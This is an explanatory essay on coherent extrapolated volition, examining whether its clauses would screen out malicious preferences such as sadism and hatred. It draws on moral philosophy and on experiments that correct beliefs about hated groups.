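# Coherent extrapolated volition and whether its clauses screen out malicious preferences

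## The 2004 proposal and what it would mean to screen out malice

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposal about what goal to give an artificial intelligence powerful enough to decide the future of humanity. Eliezer Yudkowsky set it out in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) while working at the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The AI would work out what human beings would want if they knew more, reasoned better and had become more like the people they hope to be, and it would act where those improved wishes agree. Its designers would not give it a list of moral principles or tell it to grant people's requests. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this family of approaches indirect normativity, in which designers choose a procedure for finding values rather than the values themselves. *Positive Alignment* (2026) counts CEV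 among the early versions of the idea.

Some people want the members of another group dead, some enjoy cruelty, and some believe that unbelievers deserve endless torment. A procedure that starts from everyone's wishes includes these, and it is unclear whether the improvements would remove them. habryka (2026), in *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that the great majority of people, including brutal rulers, would want a world full of flourishing beings if they reflected enough. Several readers replied that cruelty is more deeply rooted than that, and that some people would see their own cruelty clearly and still keep it.

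### Volition and decision

Yudkowsky begins with two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses it is there, but it is in box B. Fred has decided on box A, but in a sense he wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls what Fred wants in that sense his *volition*. A helper who knows where the diamond is but hands over box A does what Fred asked without helping him.

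Yudkowsky gives four reasons why giving Fred box A would not help him. Fred will be disappointed when he opens it. He will later wish he had chosen differently. He wanted the box with the diamond all along, and only chose A because he thought it was that box. And he would have chosen B if he had known the facts. All four reasons apply to Fred, so it doesn't matter which one we use, but in cases of hatred some can apply without the others. Suppose a man has his neighbour killed because he falsely believes the neighbour murdered his brother. If he never learns the truth, he may never feel disappointment or regret, but he still would not have wanted the killing had he known the facts. CEV relies mainly on what people would want if they knew the facts, so it has some effect even on hatreds that people are comfortable holding.

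The economist John Harsanyi made a similar distinction in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* (1992), between a person's actual preferences and their *informed preferences*, which are those they would have if they had all the relevant information and made full use of it. In his example, a patient named Ron has pneumonia and asks for a medicine that doesn't work on the type he has. Ron's informed preference is for the drug that works. Harsanyi is mostly correcting factual mistakes. Yudkowsky wants the AI to go further and estimate how Ron would reason with more time, who he would become if he could change himself, and how a longer life among other people would affect him.

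That is much harder than finding a diamond. Yudkowsky imagines a second Fred, a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers, and asks what this Fred would want the code of a safe superintelligence to look like. Fred would need years of education before he could answer, and different possible Freds would end up with different answers. Because a volition can't be measured directly, the AI needs a procedure for estimating it, which Yudkowsky calls a *dynamic*. The dynamic takes in Fred's brain state and whatever other information the AI has, does what Yudkowsky admits is "something complicated", and returns an estimate of what Fred would want. A programmer could give the same name to a procedure that models Fred as a potted plant and decodes the waving of the leaves, so the name doesn't guarantee that the estimate is any good. The claim that CEV would remove hatred is therefore a claim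 about a procedure that the 2004 text describes by its purpose but does not build.

### The defining sentence and the order of operations

In what he calls poetic terms, Yudkowsky defines CEV as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster ...". These four clauses are the conditions of extrapolation. The AI is to act "where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges" and where people's wishes "cohere rather than interfere". Their volition is also to be "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated, interpreted as we wish that interpreted", which means that people's own wishes settle which of their desires the AI should count, and may lead it to rewrite the procedure altogether.

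Put in working order, the steps run as follows.

1. The AI extrapolates individuals and their interaction. For each mind it estimates the effect of a set of upgrades, such as new knowledge, a year spent thinking, or fifty more years of growing up. It also models how people would influence one another, since nobody in fact grows up alone in a padded cell. Before it counts a desire, it checks whether the person would want that desire to count.
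2. It weighs the results by three quantities. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the present person, and how firm the steps to it were. *Spread* is how unpredictable or random the extrapolated wish is. *Muddle* is how far the wish contradicts itself or the person's other wishes.
3. It looks for *coherence*, meaning strong agreement among many people's clear and predictable volitions that no strong disagreement counters. Strength of feeling and settled conviction matter here as well as numbers.
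4. It acts where it finds coherence and leaves options open where it does not. If the whole picture is too chaotic to read, it is supposed to stop in plain view, by calling a programmer or shutting itself down.

Yudkowsky describes modelling individual minds because that is what he wants the AI to approximate, but he allows that a real system might use rough statistical estimates for the whole population. Such a system would not closely examine anyone's private cruelty. In the last step, the AI may also replace the procedure itself. Yudkowsky calls CEV an *initial dynamic*, a first procedure whose main job is to find out what procedure people would want next. A hateful wish that gets through the first round could therefore help determine the rules of the second.

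### What Yudkowsky took back, and the later wording

Yudkowsky declared the essay out of date before he had finished publishing it. An older entry, LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, restated this as a claim that he considered CEV itself obsolete almost immediately. That overstates what he retracted, and the current entry, LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, last edited in April 2026, no longer includes it. His actual correction was that he had confused the question of what procedure to run first with the question of what lasting arrangement would be pleasant to live under (a "Nice Place to Live", in his phrase). He decided that the rules about coherence and influence belonged to the second question. They became *auxiliary dynamics*, which an extrapolated humanity could adopt if it liked, and they would appear in the first procedure only if they did not clog it.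 He reasoned that a procedure that starts by requiring compromise is very hard to leave, because people would have to compromise even on how to end that requirement.

The definition and the four clauses kept their status, but the demoted rules include the ones that make it easier to block an action than to bring one about, which look like a natural defence against a hateful minority. Yudkowsky also says that distance, spread and muddle are ad hoc and that something more principled will probably replace them. He was least committed to the part of the proposal that people might rely on to stop malice.

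A later statement of the proposal is Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, from a website of explanatory articles on mathematics and AI. LessWrong now hosts a copy, which credits Yudkowsky and others and carries a last-edit date of August 2023. The two versions line up like this:

| The 2004 clauses | The later conditions |
|---|---|
| Knew more | Knew everything the AI knew |
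| Thought faster | Could think as fast as the AI and consider all the arguments |
| Were more the people we wished we were | Knew ourselves perfectly, with better self-control or power to modify ourselves |
| Had grown up farther together | No counterpart |

The later conditions on knowledge and argument are more demanding forms of the old ones. The third row changes more than it seems to. In 2004 the direction of change comes from a person's own ideal, so someone who wishes to be kinder is extrapolated towards kindness. The later condition relies on self-knowledge and self-control, which are abilities, and a cruel man with more self-control may just be more disciplined about his cruelty. The Arbital text leaves part of this difficulty open, since it doesn't settle which parts of the self should control which others.

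The later text omits the fourth clause from both of its lists, the one for a single person and the one for humanity. Yudkowsky had included it in 2004 partly so that the extrapolation would take in the social forces that make people nicer. He gives no reason for omitting it later, and he may have been shortening the wording rather than changing his mind. Still, an argument for CEV that relies on people civilising one another supports only the 2004 version. The later text also limits the use of CEV to a second or later superintelligence, and to people already extremely confident that they can point such a system at a complicated target.

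### What makes a preference malicious

A preference is malicious, in the sense used here, if its holder wants someone else harmed out of hatred or for the sake of the harm, and not as a means to some other good. Hassan (2025), in *The Poison in the Snake's Fang*, finds this distinction developed at length in the work of the nineteenth-century philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer. Schopenhauer's egoist will ruin another person for a small advantage, but the ruin is incidental. The malicious person wants the suffering itself and will pursue it even if that leaves him somewhat worse off. Hassan illustrates this with the film *Reservoir Dogs*. Two of its robbers shoot their way out of a failed heist and say they would rather not have killed anyone. A third tortures a captive policeman and tells him that he is doing it for amusement, not information. Schopenhauer traces hatred, vengefulness and cruelty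 to malice, as well as pleasure in misfortunes that one did nothing to cause.

The distinction matters because people who want harm as a means tend to stop wanting it once they no longer need it. habryka makes this point about dictators. A ruler who depends on a small circle of supporters has to buy off cronies and crush rivals whatever his personal wishes, but with a superintelligence he would have no rivals left to crush. If his extrapolated wishes turned out mild, that would be a result of security and plenty, not evidence that CEV can filter out malice.

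The line between valuing something as a means and valuing it as an end is not always sharp. People can come to value something for its own sake after taking it up as a means, a process Harsanyi calls transmutation. His example is an engineering student who learns mathematics because it is useful and ends up loving it. An interrogator who inflicts pain to get information might likewise come to value inflicting it for its own sake.

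A more basic objection is that malice is just egoism, since the sadist seeks his own pleasure. Hassan answers with an argument from Joseph Butler, the eighteenth-century moralist. People take pleasure in hurting someone only if they already want him hurt, just as they take pleasure in helping a friend only if they already care how the friend fares. One reader of *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad* was unconvinced, arguing that a sadist who began to feel awful each time he dominated someone would probably stop, so he must want the feeling. Another replied that this reasoning would turn every wish into a wish for the feeling of having it satisfied.

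The dispute matters in practice because a superintelligence could offer the sadist the same thrill with no victim. If he accepts, he never held a malicious preference in the strict sense, and the AI can satisfy him this way. If he refuses because the pain has to be real, his preference was malicious in that sense.

The definition of malice does not cover indifference. Much of Yudkowsky's worry in 2004 was about people too selfish to care what happens to others. Such people could vote for a terrible world without hating anyone in it, so a procedure that removed all malice would not remove that danger.

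### Four test cases

The *misinformed hater* falsely believes that a neighbouring people poisoned the wells, and wants them to suffer for it. Part of this is a wish to stop the poisoning, which is harm as a means. The rest is hatred, which in the pure case also rests entirely on the false belief. A commenter on *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad*, a May 2026 reply to habryka, doubted that real hatred depends so completely on false beliefs. The commenter suggested that a Hitler who knew everything would know his reasons were wrong, but might keep the hatred anyway because feeling superior is enjoyable.

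The *reluctant hater* hates but wishes the hatred gone. Yudkowsky's example is Fred, who wants to murder Steve but hopes to outgrow hatred altogether. His conflict resembles that of Harsanyi's smoker, Jack, who has decided to quit but keeps smoking. Jack's desire to smoke wins in practice and may also be the more intense of the two. Harsanyi nevertheless thinks Jack really prefers to quit, because he goes to a doctor for help with quitting.

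The *sadist* enjoys other people's pain. He has his facts right, doesn't want to be different, and would refuse the same thrill if nobody suffered. One of habryka's readers gave an everyday example of someone who posts images designed to trigger seizures on a forum for people with epilepsy, because they find it funny to be as hurtful as possible.

The *punisher* holds on principle that wrongdoers, or unbelievers, should suffer without end. The usual practical defences of punishment don't apply here, because endless suffering cannot reform anyone and deterrence has no use once there is nobody left to deter. The punisher could be seen as a misinformed hater whose mistake is about God, and habryka expects that very few people would still believe in hell if they knew everything there is to know. A commenter disagreed, arguing that the wish may have begun as obedience to God but since become part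 of the punisher's idea of a just world, in which case it would outlast the loss of faith.

The punisher is also the hardest of the four to classify. He says he hates nobody and wants only justice, which is surely a good. But he regards the suffering as part of justice, so he wants it for its own sake, which makes his preference malicious by the definition above. He would reject that description, and so would many people who are not cruel in any ordinary sense. Anyone who decides to screen out his wish has therefore taken a position in moral philosophy before the AI computes anything.

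A real hater often fits more than one of these types, but the pure cases are useful because they separate the kinds of support a hateful wish can have. The clause about knowing more seems to address the misinformed hater, and the clause about being the people we wish we were seems to address the reluctant one. No clause addresses the sadist or the punisher as clearly. Both start out approving of what they want, and if they would still want to keep that desire after reflection, it is *endorsed malice*.

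### What can happen to a hateful wish

At each step of the proposal, one of five things may happen to a malicious wish. It may *dissolve*, meaning the extrapolated person no longer has it. The AI may *discount* it, leaving it in the person's volition but giving it less weight because it is distant, unpredictable or confused. Other people may *outvote* it. A rule may *exclude* it regardless of what anyone wants. Or it may survive and help shape what the AI does. Any of the first four counts as screening out.

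These three ways of screening out malice differ in how much protection they give. If a malicious wish dissolves under extrapolation, nobody in the extrapolated population still holds it, although the living person may still hold it and object loudly to what the AI does in his name. If the wish is discounted, the protection lasts only as long as the weighting rules do. If it is outvoted, it remains at full strength, and its defeat depends on who else has a vote and how the votes are combined. In a 2023 note in the later text, Yudkowsky accepts that, under one way of setting up the bargaining, a tiny minority that truly wanted others to suffer could extort the whole future from everyone else.

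Excluding malice by rule does not depend on what people turn out to want, but somebody has to write the rule. *Position* (2026) describes CEV as "volitional all the way down" and proposes a fixed floor of accuracy, honesty, competence and lawfulness that even extrapolated wishes could not override. Yudkowsky's later text has a similar fallback. If the extrapolated wishes of the project's contributors reject the result for humanity as a whole, the AI reruns the extrapolation without the parts of people that would care nothing for others if given unchecked power. The rule could also come from the extrapolated population. In 2004 Yudkowsky guessed that humanity's chosen successor to CEV would contain a bill of rights, but he declined to put one into the initial dynamic.

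He declined for the sake of *neutrality*, which means giving the designers' moral views no more weight than anyone else's. He writes that programmers are "ordinary shmucks" with no claim to a larger vote. Designers give up some neutrality when they write a rule against malice themselves. They also give some up, less visibly, when they keep trying different ways of extrapolating until one removes the hatred.

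## Knowing more and the hatreds that rest on false beliefs

The clause "knew more" separates what a person wants from what the person believes about how to get it. In Yudkowsky's diamond example, Fred wants the diamond and mistakenly believes it is in box A. The AI keeps the goal, corrects the belief, and works out what Fred would then ask for. In an everyday example from Arbital, a friend asks for orange juice, but the refrigerator holds only lemonade. A helpful person brings the lemonade, guessing that the friend would have asked for it after looking inside.

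In these examples, correcting people's beliefs changes only which object they would pick. Fred still wants a diamond, and the friend still wants a drink. A hateful wish is different because its object is a person. This clause removes it only if the person's goal, once their beliefs are corrected, no longer involves harming anyone.

### Running the hater and the sadist through the clause

The misinformed hater wants the neighbouring people to suffer because he thinks they poisoned the wells, when in fact the water went bad because of natural arsenic in the rock. He wants the poisoning to stop, and when he learns about the arsenic he sees that hurting the neighbours would not make his water safe. He also wants whoever poisoned the wells to suffer, but nobody did, so this wish applies to no one. He may also by now simply hate the neighbours. In the pure case that hatred goes when the belief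 goes, but in a real person it might stay, because years of hating have given him habits and friendships that have nothing to do with water.

If people from another village turn out to have poisoned the wells, he will want them to suffer instead, just as Fred switches to box B. Even in the arsenic version, he thinks that anyone who did poison a well ought to suffer, which is a mild form of what the punisher believes. The clause protects people whom others hate because of a false belief. It does much less for people who did what their enemies accuse them of, or whose enemies hate them for something true, such as their religion or the colour of their skin.

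The sadist wants someone to be in pain for its own sake. He chooses an act because he believes that his victim can feel pain and that the act will cause it. Both beliefs are true, so there is nothing to correct. Any mistakes he makes are likely to be about technique. If he wrongly thinks that his insults wound a colleague who finds them funny, knowing more would help him choose more hurtful ones. The "coherent Caligula" of moral philosophy is an imagined tyrant who loves torture and makes no errors of fact or logic, so there is nothing to correct in his case either.

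### Brandt's case that facts can remove a desire

All this assumes that learning facts leaves a person's ends unchanged. The American philosopher Richard Brandt disagreed, and his *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) makes the strongest philosophical case that information can remove desires as well as redirect them. Sennett's *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires* explains and criticises the theory. Brandt proposed a test called *cognitive psychotherapy*, which means "confronting desires with relevant information, by repeatedly representing it", as vividly as possible and at a suitable time. A desire is rational if it would survive this treatment and irrational if it would fade.

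Brandt applied the test to things people want for their own sake, meaning things they would still want while ignoring the consequences. Malicious preferences involve wants of this kind. *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a chapter critical of the theory, explains that the treatment works mainly on old associations. As children, people link things that happened to occur together, or extend their reaction to one thing to everything that resembles it. The treatment trains them to tell the cases apart.

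Suppose a red-haired man used to beat a boy, and the boy grows up wanting red-haired men to suffer. He has no false belief for the AI to correct, because he knows that other red-haired men never hurt him. Brandt suggests that the hatred might fade if he brought this fact to mind often and vividly enough. If so, "knew more" could remove some hatreds that the diamond example does not cover.

Brandt also tried to keep other people's values out of the process by ruling out the prestige of the speaker, evaluative language, rewards and punishments, and artificially induced states such as relaxation. The patient may hear what happened and to whom, but nobody may tell him it was wrong. A designer who cares about neutrality would want the same restrictions.

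Sennett points out that Brandt's test counts a desire as rational if it persists once the person knows all the facts. Brandt accepts that some desires learned very firmly at an early age may persist in this way. Sennett's examples are the compulsive eater and the alcoholic who fully understand what they are doing to themselves. A taste for cruelty learned in a violent childhood would qualify in the same way. The test also depends only on how each person responds to the facts, so two men with the same hatred and the same facts could get opposite results.

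Sennett also doubts the evidence. Many of the real therapies that Brandt relied on combine facts with relaxation or hypnosis, so it is hard to know what the facts would do alone. Repetition and vividness are odd things to count as information, because hearing a belief a hundred times does not make it better supported. Drugs and conditioning can also change desires, so a desire that fades after exposure to facts was not necessarily a mistake. This last point is awkward for CEV, because if the hater comes to tolerate the red-haired men only after ten thousand repetitions, the AI may have worn him down without teaching him anything.

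Strengthening the treatment could make it remove more desires. Sennett reports a suggestion by the philosopher Norman Daniels that more powerful techniques could be used on desires that are clearly mistaken. But somebody would first have to decide which desires are clearly mistaken, and a designer who included cruelty would be making the moral judgement that the clause was supposed to avoid.

### The Humean objection

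The older objection comes from David Hume, who held that reason can correct people's beliefs and their choice of means but cannot by itself tell them what to want. Donald Hubin gives the example of a friend who wants only to make as much money as possible on the stock market and believes that Megamotors is a good investment. An adviser who knows that the stock will crash should steer her away from it, but this advice leaves her wish to be rich unchanged. In the same way, a man who knows everything about his victim's pain can want it to continue without making any mistake.

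Brandt could accept this and still defend his test, because he makes a claim about psychology. He thinks that some desires fade when people face the facts, whether or not logic requires it. That leaves open which desires fade, and in whom. Brandt argues that people who had gone through cognitive psychotherapy would choose to live under a broadly utilitarian moral code, but the chapter *Brandt's Instrumentalism* contends that their choice depends on benevolence they already had. On that view, learning about suffering changes the minds of people who already care about it.

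Vividness may even make things worse in the sadist's case, because he wants the pain to be real and a vivid, accurate and repeated representation of it might please him. Defenders of the clause probably picture someone who recoils when he finally grasps what his victim is going through. A milder sadist who had never fully understood that his victims were people like himself might be shaken to realise it. The clause could correct him because he was partly misinformed, but the sadist of the test case already understands that his victims are people like himself.

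### Experiments that correct beliefs about a hated group

How much real hatred rests on false beliefs is partly an empirical question. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues came close to testing the misinformed hater directly in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*. In January 2025 they recruited 1,224 American adults who believed at least one of six conspiracy theories about Jews. Each participant explained the belief and the evidence for it. One group then discussed it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an AI model instructed to debunk the theory. A second group talked to the same model about working from home. A third group only read a statement that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory.

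The debunking conversation lowered confidence in the theory by 13 points out of 100 relative to the chat about working from home. It had no significant effect on how favourably the sample as a whole saw Jews, but favourability rose by about 7 points among the 266 participants who started with an unfavourable view. When 896 people came back about five weeks later, roughly half of each change remained. The evidence on feelings was weaker than the evidence on beliefs, because a simpler comparison of the groups at five weeks found no significant difference in attitudes among the initially unfavourable.

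So some of the hostility did depend on the belief, but it is hard to say how much because the conversation only partly corrected the belief. Average confidence fell from 82 to 67, so the typical participant still leaned towards the conspiracy theory. The 7-point gain was a rise of 25%, so the unfavourable group must have started at about 29 and finished in the high 30s, still well on the unfavourable side. Fully correcting the belief might have removed the rest of the hostility. The conversation also changed beliefs somewhat less among the most antisemitic participants, for whom a screen against malice matters most.

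Participants gave very different reasons for believing the same theory, which favours an AI that can look at each mind separately. For the "Great Replacement", which alleges a plot to replace white Christians, 60% of the claims were each made by only one participant. Replies tailored to each person's reasons seem to help. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 believers in various conspiracy theories discussed their own evidence with an AI model. Their belief fell by about 20%, and the effect remained two months later.

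Most other experiments concern American political parties. *Correcting inaccurate metaperceptions reduces Americans’ support for partisan violence* (Mernyk, Pink and colleagues, 2022) found that Democrats and Republicans overestimate the other side's support for political violence by between 245% and 442%. Participants who saw the real figures next to their own guesses became less supportive of violence and less willing to take part in it, and the drop in willingness lasted at least a month. Those whose guesses had been furthest off changed most, as one would expect if the false belief had been sustaining their support for violence. The preprint reports 4,741 participants across all the studies.

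Dislike of the other party, however, did not change. The correction seems to have removed only one reason for violence, the belief that the other side was ready to use it. If the same holds for the misinformed hater, he would stop wanting to attack the neighbours but would still strongly dislike them.

Corrections have had similar effects on other kinds of hostility. In three studies with 4,154 participants, *Reducing Explicit Blatant Dehumanization by Correcting Exaggerated Meta-Perceptions* found that partisans dehumanised their opponents less after learning that their opponents dehumanised them less than they had thought. The effect was still present a week later. In an experiment on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, *Intergroup Meta-Respect Perceptions in a Context of Conflict* found that Jewish and Arab citizens became more opposed to violence after learning that most people in the other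 group opposed it.

Larger tests have been less encouraging. *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity*, by Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu and many other researchers, compared 25 short treatments on 32,059 Americans. Correcting beliefs about the other party was among the best ways to reduce support for partisan violence, but no treatment reduced it by more than 2.8 points on a 100-point scale. Average support without any treatment was only 10.8, so it had little room to fall. The treatments that most reduced dislike of the other party worked differently, for instance by introducing a sympathetic person from that party or stressing a shared identity.

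Dias, Aarslew and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting misperceptions of partisan opponents is not effective at treating democratic ills*, doubt that the false beliefs matter much. In their own experiments, with 2,846 participants, corrections had no consistent effect on animosity or support for violence, and they judged the evidence from 67 earlier statistical tests to be weak. They also followed 9,810 people over time and found that their beliefs about the other party kept shifting, which suggests that these beliefs were too unstable to sustain much hostility. *Correcting misperceptions of opposing party won't reduce polarization* (2024), a summary from the journal, reports that some participants saw and believed false statistics that made the other party look worse than they had thought, but did not become more hostile. For many partisans, the dislike may therefore come before the bad opinion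 of the other side.

### From a short intervention to full information

Effects of this kind tend to fade. *Why Depolarization is Hard* (2025) pooled 77 treatments of partisan animosity, not all of them corrections of fact, and found an average improvement of 5.4 points on a 101-point scale that decayed within two weeks. The decay matters a good deal for a public information campaign but much less for CEV, because living people forget what they read or go back to the same news channels, while the extrapolated person still knows what the AI has worked out. Keskintürk (2025), in *Experiments Can't Reduce Partisan Animosity*, quotes the same study's conclusion that such treatments are valuable for testing psychological mechanisms but are not a scalable solution to conflict. The "knew more" clause needs only a mechanism, not a scalable treatment.

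A more serious difficulty is that the experimenters chose good news, telling participants that the other side was less violent or less contemptuous than they had feared. Someone who knew everything would also know about the crimes that members of the hated group have committed, and what some of them say about him in private. *Correcting misperceptions of the other political party does not robustly reduce support* (Druckman 2023) found that corrections had no effect when people also received competing information. In one version, this was just a reminder that opinion polls are uncertain, which is true and would therefore be part of full information.

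The experiments also report averages, so a drop of a few points could mean that everyone softened slightly, or that a few people changed their minds completely while a hard core didn't change at all. The difference matters for the clause because the hard core's hatred would carry over into the later steps of CEV. The studies of partisans measured the attitudes of ordinary voters, so they offer little guidance about people who enjoy cruelty.

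### The choices inside "knew more"

To apply the clause, a designer has to decide what counts as a fact. Arbital describes the improvement as better knowledge of "declarative facts and expected outcomes", which seems meant to exclude moral claims. If the designer counted "cruelty is wrong" as a fact, malice would disappear, but only because the designer had assumed the conclusion. A statement like "She is a person just like you" is harder to classify, because it sounds like information but also works as an appeal. According to Arbital, even a phrase like "know more" seems value-laden.

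The effect of a fact also depends on how it is presented. In *Correcting Misperceptions at a Glance*, Markant, Sah and colleagues (2025) showed 483 American partisans survey results on the other party's support for violence and undemocratic practices. Some saw only the average. Others saw the average with a bar covering the middle 75% of answers, or with a dot for every answer. The average alone and the average with dots both reduced participants' own support for violence and such practices more than the bar did, though all three displays were accurate. An AI that gives an imagined hater new knowledge must also choose how to present it. It could dwell on the hated neighbours' children or on a massacre that the neighbours' grandfathers carried out, without lying in either case.

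The order in which the extrapolated person learns things, which Yudkowsky does not specify, could matter for a similar reason. A hater who first learns that nobody poisoned the wells may hear about the old massacre calmly, but if he learns about the massacre first, he may gain a new reason to hate before he loses the old one. Elsewhere in the 2004 text, Yudkowsky talks of working things out both ways and measuring how far the results differ. Doing that here would show when a hatred's survival depends on the order of learning, but not which order is right.

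Some people don't want to know. Yudkowsky's Fred refuses to consider that the diamond might be in box B, or to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, yet he would be indignant and bewildered to find box A empty. Yudkowsky calls Fred's volition on this problem muddled, and the indignation is essential to the example. A hater who won't look at the evidence about the wells is muddled in the same way if he would be horrified to find that he had killed innocent people, but not if he wouldn't care, because then his hatred never depended on the evidence.

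The text does not specify what the AI should do next. The AI could work out what the muddled hater would want if he accepted the fact, which is the natural reading of "if we knew more", or it could leave his refusal in place and give his confused wish less weight. Yudkowsky also wants people's volitions extrapolated as they wish, and a man who regards doubt as a sin may not want to be extrapolated past his faith. Overriding that wish requires a value judgement that truth matters more than his loyalty to his beliefs, though most people would probably make the same judgement.

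A designer can limit the damage from these choices by running the clause many times, with the facts in different orders and forms. If a hatred disappears every time, it very probably rested on a mistake, and removing it requires few moral views from the designer beyond a preference for truth over error. If it disappears only when the AI shows the victims' faces at length, the designer's choice of presentation is partly responsible. The sadist's wish would probably survive every run, as would the wish of anyone who hates people for what they truly are. The clause takes these ends as given, just as it does Fred's wish for a diamond, and changing that would require a judgement about which ends are bad.

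## Thinking faster and the hatreds that survive reasoning

The clause "thought faster" deals with cases where a person knows all the relevant facts but fails to see what follows from them. In Yudkowsky's example, someone plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. After an extra week of thought, he would see, and prefer, a way to do it with three ropes and a teddy bear. Yudkowsky lets the clause cover thinking smarter as well as longer, provided the change straightforwardly expands how the person already thinks, such as by adding neurons or computing power.

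He still wants the banana at the end of the week, and a man planning a murder might spend the week finding a simpler way to commit it. Extra thought changes what he wants only if he finds reasons against the goal. In Arbital's example, someone wants revenge on the Capulets, one of the feuding families in *Romeo and Juliet*, but a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations might persuade him to give it up.

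The argument about civilisation works because the man who hates the Capulets also cares about something besides killing them. It also depends on the victims' relatives being able to retaliate, as they can when humans take revenge. A superintelligence could kill every Capulet without starting a feud, and a man who thought fast enough would notice that. If the feud was his only reason for holding back, he might want his revenge again.

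### What reasoning removes and what it sharpens

Extra thought should still remove a good deal of hatred. A father who wants to kill the driver who injured his child may no longer want to a month later. A ruler who would burn his own capital to spite an invader may realise that he cares more about the capital. The misinformed hater might even conclude that his neighbours are innocent without learning anything new, if he already knows that they drink from the same wells but has never thought about what that implies.

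Inconsistent hatreds are less predictable. A man who wants all foreigners expelled but wants his foreign wife to stay can resolve the conflict by giving up either wish, and consistency alone doesn't determine which.

The "thought faster" clause helps a settled hater more than it hurts him. The sadist can plan better, and the punisher can work out a theory of desert that answers objections he couldn't answer before. Later in the procedure, settled conviction adds to a wish's weight and muddle reduces it, so a hater who reasons his way to a consistent position gives his wish more weight on both counts.

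Fanatics often reason at great length. In *An Introduction to the Philosophy of Fanaticism*, Katsafanas points to the long discussions that ISIS published on whether its fighters might enslave members of other religions. Anders Breivik emailed a manifesto of 1,518 pages to more than a thousand addresses shortly before he killed 77 people in Norway. Katsafanas calls fanatics' commitments *dialectically invulnerable*, meaning that no argument would dislodge them. A fanatic may study objections and answer them, but his commitment never depends on the outcome. Katsafanas thinks this is because the fanatic's sense of who he is depends on the commitment. If so, thinking faster might have led Breivik to elaborate his views without giving them up.

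### Caligula and the limits of coherence

Fanatics might still be making a mistake that a good enough reasoner would find. The coherent Caligula, named after the Roman emperor, makes no such mistake. The philosopher Allan Gibbard described him in *Morality as Consistency in Living* (1999) as a man who aims to make other people suffer as much as possible and whose other values all fit with that aim. Gibbard was answering Christine Korsgaard, who argues in the tradition of Immanuel Kant that consistent reasoning commits everyone to morality.

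Sharon Street accepts that such a man is conceivable and that he would have reasons to torture people. On her theory, Humean constructivism, nothing is valuable unless someone values it, and a person has a reason to do something when that reason follows from everything he values and the non-moral facts. Greif (2025), in *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism*, explains this with Street's example of two simple organisms, one of which values only survival and the other only its own death. When they come across a poisonous plant, the first has a reason to leave it alone and the second to eat it. Neither goal is a mistake, because neither organism has any other value to judge it by. Caligula is more complicated than an organism with one goal, but he also values nothing that counts against torture.

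Street defended such figures, whom she calls ideally coherent eccentrics, in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). The title refers to Derek Parfit's imaginary man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a reply to Street, discusses her point that the case changes if the man's preferences flip at midnight. His earlier selves would then be plotting to make his Tuesday self suffer, which would put him in conflict with himself. Caligula has no such conflict, because the people he wants to hurt are all other people.

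Most of us feel that Caligula must be getting something wrong. A reader commenting on *In Which My Metaethical Intuitions Have Finally Found a Home* (exapologist, 2013) says part of Street's answer is that moral reasons may differ from a person's reasons overall, so Caligula could be thoroughly immoral without reasoning badly. The reader found this hard to reconcile with the idea that moral truth also depends on people's attitudes, since Caligula would surely not be a good man whatever anyone thought of him.

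The outcome of that argument matters little for CEV. The AI extrapolates what Caligula would want if he thought faster, and calling his wish immoral doesn't change the result. How many real people resemble him is a separate question.

Most haters have other values that reasoning could draw on. Greif imagines Alex, a former member of the Ku Klux Klan who left without learning any new facts about the people he hated. If Alex had always valued kindness and equality but suppressed them, his own values already counted against the Klan, and a faster-thinking Alex could have seen that. If he was "a racist at heart", with no other values strong enough to outweigh his racism, then on Street's theory he had no decisive reason to leave, and more thinking would not have given him one.

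### Hare's fanatic and the Kantian reply

In *Freedom and Reason* (1963), the British philosopher R. M. Hare proposed a way to argue with people like the second Alex. Anyone who says a group ought to be killed must, to be consistent, accept that he ought to be killed if he belonged to it. Hare imagined persuading a Nazi that his own parents were Jews, and expected nearly everyone to give up the principle at that point. The exception, whom he called the fanatic, would reply that he and his family should die too.

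The fanatic is consistent, much like the punisher, who might agree that he would deserve hell himself if he lost his faith. Hare tried to rule out the fanatic in *Moral Thinking* (1981) by arguing that nobody can fully grasp another person's suffering without coming to want, as strongly as the sufferer does, not to suffer like that if they were in the other's place. The fanatic would then have to weigh his ideal against the suffering of all his victims as if it were his own, and hardly anyone wants anything strongly enough to outweigh that.

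Hare's argument is strong against someone who hates on principle and has never taken his victims' pain seriously. It is much weaker against Caligula, who makes no claim about what anyone ought to do and so has no principle to apply to himself. He can also agree that he would hate being tortured and still enjoy torturing others, because he knows he isn't the victim. Hare would answer that Caligula hasn't really imagined being tortured, but if "really imagining" it means being moved to stop, the argument assumes its conclusion.

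Katsafanas quotes Hare's description of fanaticism as "the refusal or inability to think critically". The AI can give a fanatic the ability by increasing his mental capacity, but it can't remove the refusal without changing what he is willing to question.

Korsgaard's reply to the sceptic is more ambitious. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011), she starts from the fact that people can step back from their desires and ask whether to act on them. When they decide that a goal is worth pursuing, they give it value, so they must already value their own capacity to choose. She calls this capacity humanity, and everyone else has it too. Anyone who values his own humanity but not other people's is therefore incoherent. A Mafioso can be loyal to his family and brave in its service, but he can't justify his way of life by principles that everyone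 could share, and to that extent he fails as a rational agent.

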